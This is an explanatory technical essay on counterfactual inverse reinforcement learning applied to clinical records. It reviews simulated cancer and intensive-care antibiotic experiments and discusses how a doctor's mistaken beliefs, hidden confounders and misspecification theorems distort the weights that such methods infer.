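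Both methods also learn only from steps that occurred. A record shows that the doctor took action $a$ in state $s$ and that state $s'$ followed. To evaluate a new policy, the analyst adds the features expected after the new policy's action in $s'$. If the doctor never took that action in such a state, the data don't determine this value, and the error spreads back through the equation to earlier states. Bica and colleagues call this the cold-start problem for deep successor features, whose estimates are heavily biased unless the first policy is already close to the expert's, so the analyst has to imitate the expert before finding out what the expert wants.

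Counterfactual $\mu$-learning can start from random weights because the model supplies a next history for every action. The older model-based IRL learns a simulator and uses it to simulate each policy to the end, so small errors can build up over a long illness. Counterfactual $\mu$-learning predicts a single step from a recorded history and uses its running estimate for the remaining steps.

Counterfactual IRL can start from any history because it relies on the model where data are scarce. If doctors almost never withheld antibiotics from feverish patients, deep successor features would have little basis for evaluating a policy that does. The method would still produce an estimate, but its accuracy would depend on how well the estimator extrapolates from a few unusual cases. Every training update also starts from a recorded history, so the network has to extrapolate the values at the constructed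 histories $h'$. The requirement that every action have some chance of being chosen guarantees that unusual cases appear in unlimited data, but a hospital's records may not contain enough of them.

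## Simulated cancer patients and intensive-care antibiotics: what the tests show

Bica and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cancer patients, choosing the expert's weights themselves so they could check whether the method recovered those weights. They then applied it to hospital records of antibiotic treatment, where nobody knows the doctors' true weights.

### Six simulated experts

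At each step of the simulation, the expert either treats the patient ($a_t = 1$) or doesn't ($a_t = 0$). The tumour volume $u$ and the side effects $z$ depend on their own last five values and on the last five decisions:

$$u_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} u_{t-i} - 2.5\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_{t-i} + 2.5 + \epsilon_t,$$

$$z_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{t-i} + 0.5\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_{t-i} - 5 + \eta_t.$$

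The noise terms $\epsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ have a standard deviation of 0.1. Without treatment, the tumour grows to 2.5 above its recent average, and each treatment in the last five steps reduces its size by 2.5. One treatment every five steps therefore keeps it roughly steady.

Bica and colleagues describe side effects that rise with treatment and fall without it, but the constants in their preprint do not produce this. Five treatments in a row add only 2.5, but the equation subtracts 5, so side effects would fall whatever the expert did. The $-5$ is probably a misprint.

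Patients start with a tumour volume of about 30 and side effects of about 2. The simulation ends when the tumour disappears or reaches 50, when side effects reach 15, or after 20 steps.

The expert's reward is a weighted sum of the next tumour volume and the next side effects, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. A cautious expert has weights of $-0.3$ on the tumour and $-0.7$ on side effects, an aggressive expert has the reverse, and a third weights both at $-0.5$. Each of the three has a far-sighted version, with a discount factor of 0.99, and a short-sighted one, with 0.5. An outcome five steps away keeps 95% of its importance for a far-sighted expert and 3% for a short-sighted one.

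Each expert is a neural network trained by Q-learning in the simulator. It then treated 10,000 simulated patients, choosing treatment more often when it estimated that treatment had a higher value. Its choices are partly random, which satisfies the overlap assumption, but they also depend on the history, which creates the confounding that the method has to correct. The analyst knows the discount factor but not the weights or the equations.

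### What the baselines isolate

One baseline runs the same algorithm as counterfactual IRL but predicts the next readings with an ordinary recurrent network, which does not correct for confounding. A gap between the two suggests that the correction helps, but the networks also differ in architecture, so a cleaner comparison would use the Counterfactual Recurrent Network with its balancing term switched off. An ordinary regression on the full history has no bias one step ahead when data are unlimited, so any benefit of balancing here must come from better predictions with limited data.

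Another baseline predicts from the current readings alone, and its policies also use only those readings. Comparing it with the uncorrected network shows how much the history helps. History is bound to matter in this simulation because the equations use values from up to five steps back.

Deep successor features, the batch method from 2019, learn only from recorded transitions. This baseline tests the effect of how policies are evaluated, but it also ignores history, so a poor result could come from either its evaluation method or the missing history.

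### Returns, matched actions and weights

Bica and colleagues scored each method in two ways. The return is the total reward that the learned policy collects when it treats new patients in the simulator, averaged over 1,000 patients. Action matching is the share of the expert's decisions that the learned policy would also have made. These are the results for the two cautious experts:

| Method | Return, discount 0.99 | Actions matched, discount 0.99 | Return, discount 0.5 | Actions matched, discount 0.5 |
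|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings only | −3.78 | 62.5% | −4.51 | 52.4% |
| Full history, no correction | −3.23 | 77.8% | −4.43 | 66.3% |
| Deep successor features | −3.56 | 75.4% | −4.11 | 80.2% |
| Counterfactual IRL | −2.89 | 81.8% | −2.79 | 89.5% |
| The expert | −2.72 | | −2.65 | |

Counterfactual IRL had the best score on both measures for all six experts. It closed 90% of the gap in return between the best baseline and the expert when the expert was impatient and cautious, but only 21% when the expert was impatient with equal weights.

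The source of the improvement also varied by expert. With the patient, cautious expert, adding history raised action matching by 15.3 percentage points, and replacing the uncorrected network with counterfactual IRL added 4.0. With the impatient expert, the same two changes added 13.9 and 23.2 points, respectively.

The two measures can also disagree. Deep successor features matched 80.2% of the impatient cautious expert's actions, yet their return was $-4.11$ against the expert's $-2.65$. One reason is that the matching test always gives the policy a history the expert produced. If the policy lets the tumour grow at one step, it still starts the next step with the expert's patient, whose tumour is under control, whereas in the return test it has to treat the patient it has made worse.

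The right benchmark for action matching is below 100%, because the experts act partly at random. Even an analyst who knew their preferences exactly would fail to predict some of their decisions.

To test whether the method recovers the weights, Bica and colleagues trained it and the two model-based baselines ten times each on the patient cautious expert. They left out deep successor features because its weights apply to the internal activations of a neural network. Counterfactual IRL came closest to the true weights of $-0.3$ and $-0.7$. The uncorrected network also gave side effects the larger weight, but its weights varied much more from run to run. The baseline without history did not recover the right trade-off.

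This is the most direct evidence for the method, but it comes from an easy case. The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect behaviour, so once the signs are right, the method only has to find one ratio. Here the expert cares 2.33 times as much about side effects as about the tumour. The true reward also has exactly the form that the method assumes, and it doesn't depend on a third outcome that the analyst left out.

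### Antibiotics in intensive care

The hospital study used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Bica and colleagues took 6,631 patients who received antibiotics and estimated how much weight doctors put on eight readings: temperature, white blood cell count, glucose, platelets, haemoglobin, blood pressure, blood oxygen and breathing rate. Lowering the temperature had the largest weight, and white blood cell count had the second largest. This agrees with medical guidelines, since both readings are signs of infection.

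On the fifth of the data held out for testing, counterfactual IRL matched the doctors' antibiotic decisions more often than any baseline. The uncorrected network matched 77.5% of the decisions, deep successor features 73.5% and the baseline without history 70.1%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors gave antibiotics. If doctors gave them at 80% of the recorded steps, a rule that always predicted antibiotics would match 80% of decisions and reveal nothing about the doctors' priorities. The ranking of the methods is more informative, and counterfactual IRL ranks first here, as it did in the simulation.

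The weight on temperature is ambiguous even if the method has estimated it well. A doctor may give antibiotics to bring a fever down, or because fever is a sign of an infection that could kill the patient. In the second case, the weight on temperature may reflect the doctor's concern for survival, which is not among the eight outcomes.

Agreement with guidelines is also weak support for the weights. Bica and colleagues want to use the method to compare how different doctors and hospitals treat patients, and the interesting cases are the ones where doctors depart from the guidelines. An auditor who trusts the weights only when they resemble the guidelines can't use the method to find those departures.

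### When the reward isn't a weighted sum

A more basic problem in medicine is that doctors usually want to keep a reading within a range, and a weighted sum can't reward that. Under a weighted sum, if a lower temperature is better at 40°C, it is also better at 36°C, and the reward keeps rising as the patient gets colder. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) also explained treatment by predicted outcomes, but gave each outcome its own curve, so the reward can peak at a normal value. They compared their method with counterfactual IRL in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with eight possible combinations of treatments.

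Chang and colleagues used the simulator's true transition probabilities in place of an estimated model, so errors in predicting outcomes could not affect the results. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns were as follows (higher is better):

| Method | True reward is a weighted sum | True reward is a sum of curves |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin IRL on current readings | 1.631 | −6.112 |
| Counterfactual IRL | 1.629 | −7.637 |
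| Chang and colleagues' method | 1.682 | −0.894 |
| The expert | 1.708 | −0.883 |

When the true reward was a weighted sum, counterfactual IRL did well but no better than the older max-margin method that looks at current readings, though it did have an advantage with a discount factor of 0.5 (0.341 against 0.316, with the expert at 0.345). When the true reward was a sum of curves, both methods failed badly. The form of the reward caused the failure, and a better causal model would not have prevented it.

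Chang and colleagues also studied how doctors treat low blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise it, using 9,404 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. They compared two versions of their own method, one with curves and one with a plain weighted sum. The version with curves matched the doctors' actions 74.7% of the time, and the version with a weighted sum matched them 74.8% of the time. They did not run the original counterfactual IRL algorithm on these records.

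The weights in the second version made little medical sense. They favoured lower systolic blood pressure in patients whose problem was low blood pressure, and less consciousness over more. The corresponding policy gave only fluids and no vasopressors, which the real doctors used. Chang and colleagues think that a linear model fitted to nonlinear preferences compensates by flipping the signs of the weights on correlated readings. The weights in the antibiotic study could have the same problem, because temperature and white blood cell count can rise together in an infection, although the weights' match with the guidelines gives no sign of it.

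High action matching can also come from imitation. Early in training, Chang and colleagues push their policy towards copying the doctors' behaviour directly. Without that step, the version with curves matched only 12.9% of actions. They warn that such steps can give a policy a high score on this measure even if the learned reward is poor.

Curves are not a complete solution. Chang and colleagues' model gave a high reward to a dangerous systolic blood pressure of around 200. They attribute this to the type of model they used.

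### Experts who know the true effects

None of these experiments tests the correct-beliefs assumption. Bica and colleagues' simulated experts learned the effects of treatment in the same simulator that later produced the records, so their beliefs were correct apart from any errors left over from training. In the sepsis simulation, Chang and colleagues computed the expert's optimal policy from the true transition probabilities and gave the analyst the same probabilities, so both the expert and the analyst had correct beliefs.

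Bica and colleagues' simulation tests whether the analyst can estimate the dynamics from records well enough to recover the weights of an expert who knows those dynamics. To test the assumption that the expert's beliefs are correct, a researcher could train the expert in a simulator where each treatment reduces the tumour by 1.5, then have it treat patients for whom each treatment reduces the tumour by 2.5. The analyst would estimate the true effect from the records, and the researcher could compare the inferred weights with the expert's actual weights.

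The hospital records can't provide this test because they contain neither the doctors' true weights nor the effects the doctors expected. Matching the doctors' actions is not enough, since a wrong assumption about what they expect, paired with wrong weights, can predict the same decisions as the truth. Bica and colleagues say that they do not assume doctors compute the predicted outcomes, and that the weights describe how doctors are "effectively behaving". This reasonably defends the weights as a summary of behaviour, but not as an account of what doctors care about.

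Later work on clinical IRL covers other ways doctors and analysts can differ. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about information that doctors have but the records lack. In its example, treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. Every doctor chooses correctly, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An analyst using standard IRL may then misread the doctors' reasons and conclude that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors are making a mistake, even though the doctors' beliefs are correct.

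Doctors also make real mistakes. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study of treatment preferences, lists optimal or near-optimal decisions as an assumption of clinical IRL. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) relax this assumption. They run IRL on intensive-care data, remove the patient records in which treatment departs far from what other clinicians do, and run IRL again on the rest to infer priorities. The benefit varied by disease, and the effects differed between demographic groups.

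This kind of pruning can remove one doctor's unusual error, but not a false belief that most doctors share. If most doctors on a ward overestimate a drug and one judges it correctly, that one doctor's decisions look deviant.

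## A doctor who misjudges a drug: what the method assumes about knowledge

A doctor chooses a treatment based on what they expect it to do. Counterfactual IRL replaces those expectations with the analyst's estimates, and Bica and colleagues' algorithm does this in three places.

The reward's features are the model's estimates of each treatment's outcome, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h]$, whereas the doctor would use their own expectations, $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h]$. This affects how the method scores the treatments the doctor rejected. It also affects the scores of the treatments the doctor gave, because the expert's feature expectations sum the outcomes the model predicts for those treatments, not the outcomes the doctor expected.

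The estimates also determine the next history, $h'$, which contains the model's predicted readings. A doctor who thinks the drug barely works would expect a sicker patient next week.

Q-learning then uses the features and the predicted histories to find the best policy for a given set of weights. That policy is best for someone who believes the estimates. The projection step adjusts the weights until such a person would do roughly what the doctor did, so the weights can reflect a difference between the doctor's beliefs and the estimates.

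An analyst who knew the doctor's beliefs could use them in all three places. The recorded histories would have to stay unchanged, because the patient's responses depend on the drug's actual effects, not on the doctor's beliefs about them.

### An aggressive doctor who looks cautious

An invented example with a single decision shows what the replacement does to the weights. Let $\delta_u$ be the drug's true effect on tumour volume (the volume with the drug minus the volume without it) and $\delta_z$ its true effect on side effects. The doctor believes in effects $\tilde\delta_u$ and $\tilde\delta_z$, and treats when

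$$w_u \tilde\delta_u + w_z \tilde\delta_z > 0.$$

Both weights are negative. A drug that shrinks the tumour has a negative $\delta_u$, so the first term counts in favour of treatment and the second counts against it.

Suppose that each belief is a constant multiple of the truth, $\tilde\delta_u = c_u \delta_u$ and $\tilde\delta_z = c_z \delta_z$. A multiple of 1 is a correct belief, and 0.25 means that the doctor believes in a quarter of the real effect. The rule becomes

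$$(w_u c_u)\, \delta_u + (w_z c_z)\, \delta_z > 0.$$

A doctor with correct beliefs and weights of $w_u c_u$ and $w_z c_z$ would follow the same rule. An analyst who estimates the true effects perfectly will therefore recover weights proportional to $w_k c_k$ for each outcome $k$.

An aggressive doctor might put weights of $-0.7$ on the tumour and $-0.3$ on side effects. In this example, she is right about side effects but thinks the drug has only a quarter of its true effect on the tumour. Multiplying each weight by the fraction of the true effect she believes in gives $-0.175$ and $-0.3$. Rescaled so that their sizes add up to 1, these are about $-0.37$ and $-0.63$, which are the weights of a cautious doctor.

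For one of her patients, the drug would shrink the tumour by 0.3 and add 0.2 to side effects. With correct beliefs, she would weigh a benefit of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ against a harm of $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ and treat. But she expects the tumour to shrink by only 0.075, so she weighs 0.0525 against 0.06 and doesn't treat. The analyst sees her turn down a large benefit to avoid a smaller harm.

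A smaller error would also make her look cautious, as long as she believes the drug has less than 43% of its actual effect on the tumour. If she believed it had half its actual effect on each outcome, the method would still recover the right weights, because only the ratio of $c_u$ to $c_z$ matters. Under the noisy-choice rule, she would only look more erratic than she is, because halving both believed effects changes her behaviour in the same way as halving $\beta$.

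Some errors distort the weights much more. A doctor who has never heard of a side effect has $c_z = 0$, so he or she appears indifferent to it. A doctor who thinks a drug raises blood pressure when it lowers it has a negative $c_z$, so the inferred weight has the wrong sign and the doctor appears to want the opposite of the effect he or she is aiming for.

### What more records would reveal

The misinformed aggressive doctor and the well-informed cautious one treat exactly the same patients, because their decisions depend only on the products $w_k c_k$. As with the driver on the slower road, we can't tell them apart by collecting more records of the same kind of decision.

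Records of a second treatment might help. Suppose the same doctor judges radiotherapy correctly. Her decisions about radiotherapy would imply weights of $-0.7$ and $-0.3$, while those about the drug imply $-0.37$ and $-0.63$. No single pair of weights fits both sets of decisions, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong, but not what it is. The doctor might instead be cautious, right about the drug, and convinced that radiotherapy shrinks tumours four times as much as it does.

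An error that varies between patients can also cause poor fit. If the doctor underestimates the drug only in older patients, she will seem more cautious with them than with younger patients, and one pair of weights will mispredict some of her decisions. An analyst could attribute the poor fit to carelessness, or to a real reluctance to put older patients through side effects.

A more flexible reward would fit the doctor's decisions better and make the error harder to find. An analyst who let the weights depend on age would reproduce all of the doctor's decisions, but would wrongly attribute to her a preference about age.

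The doctor's beliefs can also change during the period the records cover. If she gradually discovers how well the drug works, the tumour weight that fits her decisions moves from $-0.37$ to $-0.7$. Bica and colleagues keep the weights fixed over time and suggest time-varying weights as future work. With that extension, the analyst would conclude that the doctor's priorities had changed, when she had only learned how well the drug works.

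### Planning several steps ahead

Multiplying each weight by a constant accounts for the error in a single decision, but it can fail when the doctor plans ahead. It would still work if every dose removed a fixed amount of tumour and nothing else depended on the tumour's size, because each future benefit would shrink by the same factor. In most treatment plans, however, the patient's condition determines which options are available later, so the benefits may not all shrink by the same factor.

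Suppose surgeons can remove a tumour once its volume is 0.3 or less. We ignore any harm from the operation itself. A patient has a tumour of volume 1.0 and can have up to two doses of the drug. Each dose really shrinks the tumour by 0.4 and adds 0.25 to side effects, but the doctor believes it shrinks the tumour by only 0.1. The doctor cares about the final tumour volume and the total side effects, with her usual weights of $-0.7$ and $-0.3$.

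The doctor expects two doses to leave a tumour of 0.8, which is too large for surgery. She estimates a benefit of $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ and a penalty of $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, so she doesn't treat. She also rejects a single dose, because its estimated benefit of 0.07 is less than its penalty of 0.075. Two doses would actually shrink the tumour to 0.2, and surgeons could then remove the rest.

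A doctor who knows all this and has the rescaled weights, $-0.175$ and $-0.3$, would treat, because two doses and an operation bring a benefit of $0.175 \times 1.0 = 0.175$ against the same 0.15 penalty for side effects. The rescaled weights therefore no longer predict the misinformed doctor's decision not to treat. To explain that decision, the analyst needs a weight on the tumour less than half as large as the weight on side effects. Weights of $-0.3$ and $-0.7$ would do, but these are the reverse of her real weights.

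The distortion is larger here because her error about the drug causes a second error, about whether surgery will ever be possible. In a long illness, such errors can compound, and then no simple formula relates the recovered weights to the real ones.

### Describing how doctors behave

Bica and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that their weights only describe how a doctor is effectively behaving. They don't claim that experts share the analyst's causal assumptions or have linear rewards. They want to use the description to audit doctors, check that policies are sensible and find variation in clinical practice.

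The formal set-up is more ambitious. It assumes an expert who tries, perhaps unsuccessfully, to maximise a reward with "true" weights, and the stated aim is to recover those weights. Allowing for failure covers a doctor who makes occasional mistakes. But the doctor in the example has different effects in mind from the estimated ones, so she isn't trying to maximise a reward built from the estimates.

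In the one-decision example, the weights summarise the doctor's behaviour well. They predict every decision she makes and correctly describe the trade-off she makes in practice. She treats only when the drug removes at least 1.71 units of tumour for each unit of side effects. A hospital has good reason to care about this number whatever the doctor believes, because her patients experience the real outcomes. When she plans over several steps, or her error varies between patients, the summary is only as accurate as the weights' fit to her decisions.

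The weights misrepresent the doctor's preferences. An auditor who took them at face value might urge her to care more about tumours, but she already cares about them more than twice as much as about side effects. She needs to see the results of a drug trial. Likewise, if the weights differ between two hospitals, the reason could be a difference in what their doctors know. Bica and colleagues hope that comparing doctors in this way can help update clinical guidelines, and for that purpose it matters whether doctors disagree about values or about what a drug does.

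The analyst's model also mispredicts what the doctor will do once she learns the drug's true effect. The analyst's estimates of the effect were already correct, so the model stays the same and predicts that she will go on as before. Instead, she will start treating whenever the drug removes at least 0.43 units of tumour per unit of side effects. If this ratio were spread evenly between 0 and 2 among her patients, the model would be wrong about 64% of them.

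### What the doctor believes and what the records leave out

The assumption that the doctor's beliefs are correct is about the doctor's mind, while the assumption of no hidden confounders is about the analyst's records. The two are easy to confuse because both concern knowledge and either can distort the weights if it is false.

The one-decision formula can cover both problems. The analyst works with estimated effects $\hat\delta_k$, so the multiple that distorts each weight is really

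$$c_k = \tilde\delta_k / \hat\delta_k,$$

the believed effect divided by the estimated one. A mistaken doctor changes the top of this fraction, and a hidden confounder changes the bottom. Suppose that the aggressive doctor is right about everything, but the analyst's records omit how ill her patients were, and the analyst therefore finds only half of the drug's effect on the tumour. Then $c_u = 2$, and the weights come out as $-0.82$ and $-0.18$, so she looks more aggressive than she is. If the doctor and the analyst made the same mistake about the drug, the fraction would be 1 and the weights would be right.

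Better records would correct only the bottom of the fraction, and a questionnaire about what the doctor expects would correct only the top.

Hidden information usually does more than bias an average effect, because the doctor uses it to treat patients differently when they look identical to the analyst. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, omitting blood pressure makes correct decisions look like mistakes.

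*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the usual way of evaluating policies fails. The reward is $\alpha Y$, for an outcome $Y$ and some positive weight $\alpha$, and the expert earns $\alpha$ on average. Judged from the records, an imitator could earn just as much with any policy, but the policy obtained from IRL earns only $0.5\alpha$.

The same numbers would arise in a hypothetical ward where half the patients have one strain of an infection, half have another, and each of two antibiotics cures a different strain. The doctor can tell the strains apart by a smell that isn't recorded, and prescribes the matching drug. Every patient recovers, so both antibiotics appear to cure everyone who takes them. An imitator who can't smell the difference will cure half the patients with either drug.

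In counterfactual IRL, this analyst would estimate that switching antibiotics has no effect on recovery. The doctor's choices would then carry no information about how much she values recovery, even though her beliefs are all correct and she chose correctly every time because recovery is her main goal.

Researchers on imitation learning have begun to distinguish between hidden variables by who can see them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) splits the hidden confounder at each moment into two parts,

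$$u_t = (u_t^o, u_t^\varepsilon).$$

The expert sees $u_t^o$, but the imitator doesn't. Nobody sees $u_t^\varepsilon$, which disturbs both the state and the expert's action, as fluctuating operating costs might in a business. The next state depends on both $u_t^o$ and $u_t^\varepsilon$, while the reward $r(s_t, a_t, u_t^o)$ depends only on the state, the action and $u_t^o$. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same split.

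On a ward, the smell that identifies the strain would belong to $u_t^o$. A faulty pump that changes a patient's dose without anyone noticing might belong to $u_t^\varepsilon$. The two parts need different treatment because $u_t^o$ contains reasons for the expert's decision and $u_t^\varepsilon$ contains only noise. According to the 2025 paper, the noise at moments far apart is often independent, so an analyst may be able to work out the expert's rule using older readings that today's noise doesn't affect.

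This framework describes what the expert sees but not how she interprets it. A doctor can notice the smell and still be wrong about which antibiotic cures that strain. An analyst who recovered $u_t^o$ perfectly would still need to know the doctor's subjective dynamics to infer her goals from her decisions.

### Varied choices from an expert who should be optimal

The overlap assumption requires the expert's choices to vary, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) relies on the expert tending to choose well. Bica and colleagues reconcile the two by treating the expert's choices as partly random, and they say that their causal assumptions don't constrain the IRL problem.

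This works in principle, but the more strongly the doctor's choices depend on her goals, the less treatment varies among similar patients, and the harder its effects are to estimate. Under the noisy-choice rule, if $\beta$ times the difference in value between treating and not treating is 5, the doctor treats 99.3% of such patients. An analyst can then observe what happens without treatment in only 7 of every 1,000. If the doctor tossed a coin instead, the analyst could estimate the effects of treatment very well but learn nothing about her goals from her decisions. In the cancer simulation, Bica and colleagues set this balance themselves with a parameter that controls how strongly the expert's choices depend on the value of treatment.

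On a real ward, nobody sets the amount of variation in treatment, and the source of that variation matters. An optimal doctor would treat two patients with the same history the same way, unless she was indifferent between the treatments. If the records show different treatments for patients who look identical, then either the doctor's choices are partly random or she saw something that the records omit. Only the random variation can safely be used to estimate treatment effects.

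Doctors who disagree about a drug can also provide overlap. If one thinks it works and another doesn't, similar patients will get different treatments for reasons that may have nothing to do with their condition, which helps an analyst estimate the drug's effects. But at most one of the doctors has correct beliefs, so their disagreement will distort the weights if the analyst fits a single set to both.

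### Accurate predictions from the wrong goal

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans discussed a proposal to have AI systems learn human values through IRL. They considered what happens when the analyst is wrong about what the agent knows. If the agent knows more than the analyst thinks, a sensible plan can look irrational. If the agent knows less, the analyst may conclude that the agent doesn't value something it simply failed to get.

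One of their examples is a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer some other goal, such as going for a walk. Another example is a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may wrongly believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

The drug example is an extreme case of the one-decision formula. If the drug has no effect on the tumour, then $\delta_u = 0$ and no weight on the tumour can explain why a doctor prescribes it. The inequality requires a positive weight on side effects, so the analyst has to conclude that the doctor wants them.

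Steinhardt and Evans also explain why checking predictions may not catch the error. In their example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that represents the person's goal correctly but is slightly wrong about how the task leads to it could predict less accurately.

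A wrong model can also lead to very confident conclusions, as a small simulation showed. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, an analyst whose model assumes that she plans optimally, apart from random mistakes, is almost certain that she doesn't care about the task, while one whose model allows for procrastination never becomes certain of this. The false assumption here is about Alice's self-control, not her beliefs, but both kinds of error lead the analyst to attribute behavior to the agent's goals when it has another cause.

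They consider the objection that, in real life, the details of people's behavior would reveal their goals. For example, a student who studies to pass an exam reads different pages from one who enjoys reading. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, because researchers had expected models based on grammar to predict text better than simple statistics of word sequences, but the simple models predicted it better. They suggest identifying the predictions that depend most on the reward and focusing on getting those right. For the doctor who misjudges a drug, these would be predictions of her decisions just after she reads a new trial.

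### How far the inferred reward can stray

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a general mathematical form. They describe the analyst's assumption about how the agent chooses as a function $f$, which turns a reward into a policy, and the way the agent really chooses as another function, $g$. If the agent's real reward is $R^*$, an analyst with unlimited data arrives at some reward $R_h$ that satisfies

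$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

For an agent with false beliefs, planning in $f$ uses the analyst's dynamics $\hat P$, while planning in $g$ uses the agent's dynamics $\tilde P$. Skalse and Abate asked when the analyst can be sure that $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same optimal policies. For all the standard models of choice, the analyst can be sure of this only with exactly the right dynamics.

That test is strict, because a reward that leads to one slightly different decision fails it just as a completely opposite reward does. The 2022 paper presumes that if the dynamics are nearly right, the optimal policies will be similar to the true ones, and leaves the question for later work.

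Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this can't be guaranteed. They measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure first removes differences that never affect which of two policies is better, then scales both rewards to the same size and compares what is left. The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and Skalse and Abate regard 0.5 as very large.

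They call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ if an analyst who assumes $f$ is guaranteed to find a reward within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one when the agent really follows $g$. Their theorem on wrong dynamics applies to any model of choice $f_P$ that depends only on the expected reward of each action under $P$, and not on how the reward is spread over the possible next states. This includes perfect optimality and the common noisy versions. In the notation used here:

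> If $\hat P \neq \tilde P$, then $f_{\hat P}$ is not $\epsilon$-robust to $f_{\tilde P}$ for any $\epsilon < 0.5$.

The result holds however close $\hat P$ and $\tilde P$ are. An invented example shows how a tiny error can have a large effect. The analyst thinks a drug cures 50% of patients, and the doctor thinks it cures 51%. Any reward can be changed by adding 1,000 points when a treated patient recovers and subtracting 1,000 when a treated patient doesn't. At a cure rate of 50% the two changes cancel on average, so the analyst expects the same behaviour with or without them and can't rule them out.

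At a cure rate of 51%, the changes make treatment more attractive by $0.51 \times 1{,}000 - 0.49 \times 1{,}000 = 20$ points, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. If we used a million points instead of a thousand, the difference would be 20,000.

Even an analyst who is right about the agent's beliefs can't rely on the inferred reward in a new environment. Skalse and Abate found that many models of choice leave too much ambiguity about the reward to guarantee good decisions when the environment's dynamics differ even slightly from the original.

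These theorems are about guarantees, so they depend on worst cases, which can be strange. Few analysts would take seriously a reward in which thousands of points happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may remove such cases. For example, if only one transition earns any reward, a wrong discount factor may do no harm, although this is because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best. A limit also helps only if the agent's true reward satisfies it.

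Counterfactual IRL allows only one weight per outcome, and the sizes of the weights can add up to at most 1, so large cancelling rewards of this kind are impossible. In the one-decision example, a doctor who believes the drug has 95% of its real effect on the tumour gets weights of $-0.69$ and $-0.31$ instead of $-0.7$ and $-0.3$, so a small error in belief changes the weights only slightly. The limit does not stop a larger error from distorting them. A doctor who believes the drug has only a quarter of its real effect gets weights of $-0.37$ and $-0.63$, which satisfy the limit just as well as her real ones.

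## Players who misjudge a game's controls: inferring beliefs when the goal is known

If we know what someone wants, we can infer something about their beliefs from their decisions. The aggressive doctor thinks a drug has only a quarter of its true effect on tumours. Suppose her hospital gives her simulated patients and tells her to weigh tumour volume and side effects equally. With correct beliefs, she would treat whenever the drug removed more tumour than it added in side effects. She treats only when it removes four times as much, so the analyst can work out that she expects a quarter of the real benefit relative to the harm. Her decisions about real patients fit weights of $-0.37$ and $-0.63$. Dividing the first by 0.25 and rescaling gives her real weights, $-0.7$ and $-0.3$.

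*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turned these two stages into a general method. The analyst first uses tasks with a known reward to find the subjective dynamics under which a person's actions are close to optimal, then uses those dynamics to infer the reward on a new task.

This only works if the person's beliefs are the same in both stages. Reddy and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for someone who has practised with a system, such as a remote-controlled robot, and still finds it hard to control.

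### Fitting beliefs to actions

Since the outcomes in the records come from the real dynamics, the analyst has to infer the person's beliefs from the actions themselves. Reddy and colleagues use the noisy-choice rule with $\beta = 1$, so on training task $i$ the probability of an action is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q_i(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q_i(s,a'))}.$$

The values $Q_i$ must be the ones that a person with beliefs $\tilde P$ would calculate from the task's reward $R_i$:

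$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp(Q_i(s,a)).$$

This is a version of the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of the states that may follow. $V_i$ is a softened maximum. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time and $V_i$ is 2.31.

Without the Bellman equation, the analyst could pick any values that fit the actions and would learn nothing about $\tilde P$. Let $\delta_i(s,a)$ be the left side of the first equation minus the right. Ideally, the analyst would find the values and beliefs that make the observed actions most probable while keeping every $\delta_i$ at zero. Reddy and colleagues approximate this by minimising

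$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2,$$

where $D_i$ contains the recorded decisions on task $i$. The first term is large when the fitted values make the person's actions improbable, and the second is large when the values don't follow from the reward and the beliefs. The constant $\rho$ sets how strictly the fit enforces the Bellman equation. Each task has its own $Q_i$, but all tasks share one $\tilde P$.

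A continuous environment has too many states to check them all, so Reddy and colleagues check the equation at states and actions sampled from random play. They also usually assume that the person expects each action to lead to a single next state.

Since the analyst fixes the rewards in advance, their scale also determines how careful the person is assumed to be. Doubling every reward would lower the predicted number of mistakes. A person who makes more mistakes than the model predicts may therefore appear to have false beliefs.

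### When several beliefs fit equally well

Knowing the reward lets us infer only part of what an agent believes from its choice. If we know that the driver who takes road B only wants to arrive quickly, we can conclude that the driver thinks B is faster, but not whether by one minute or by twenty.

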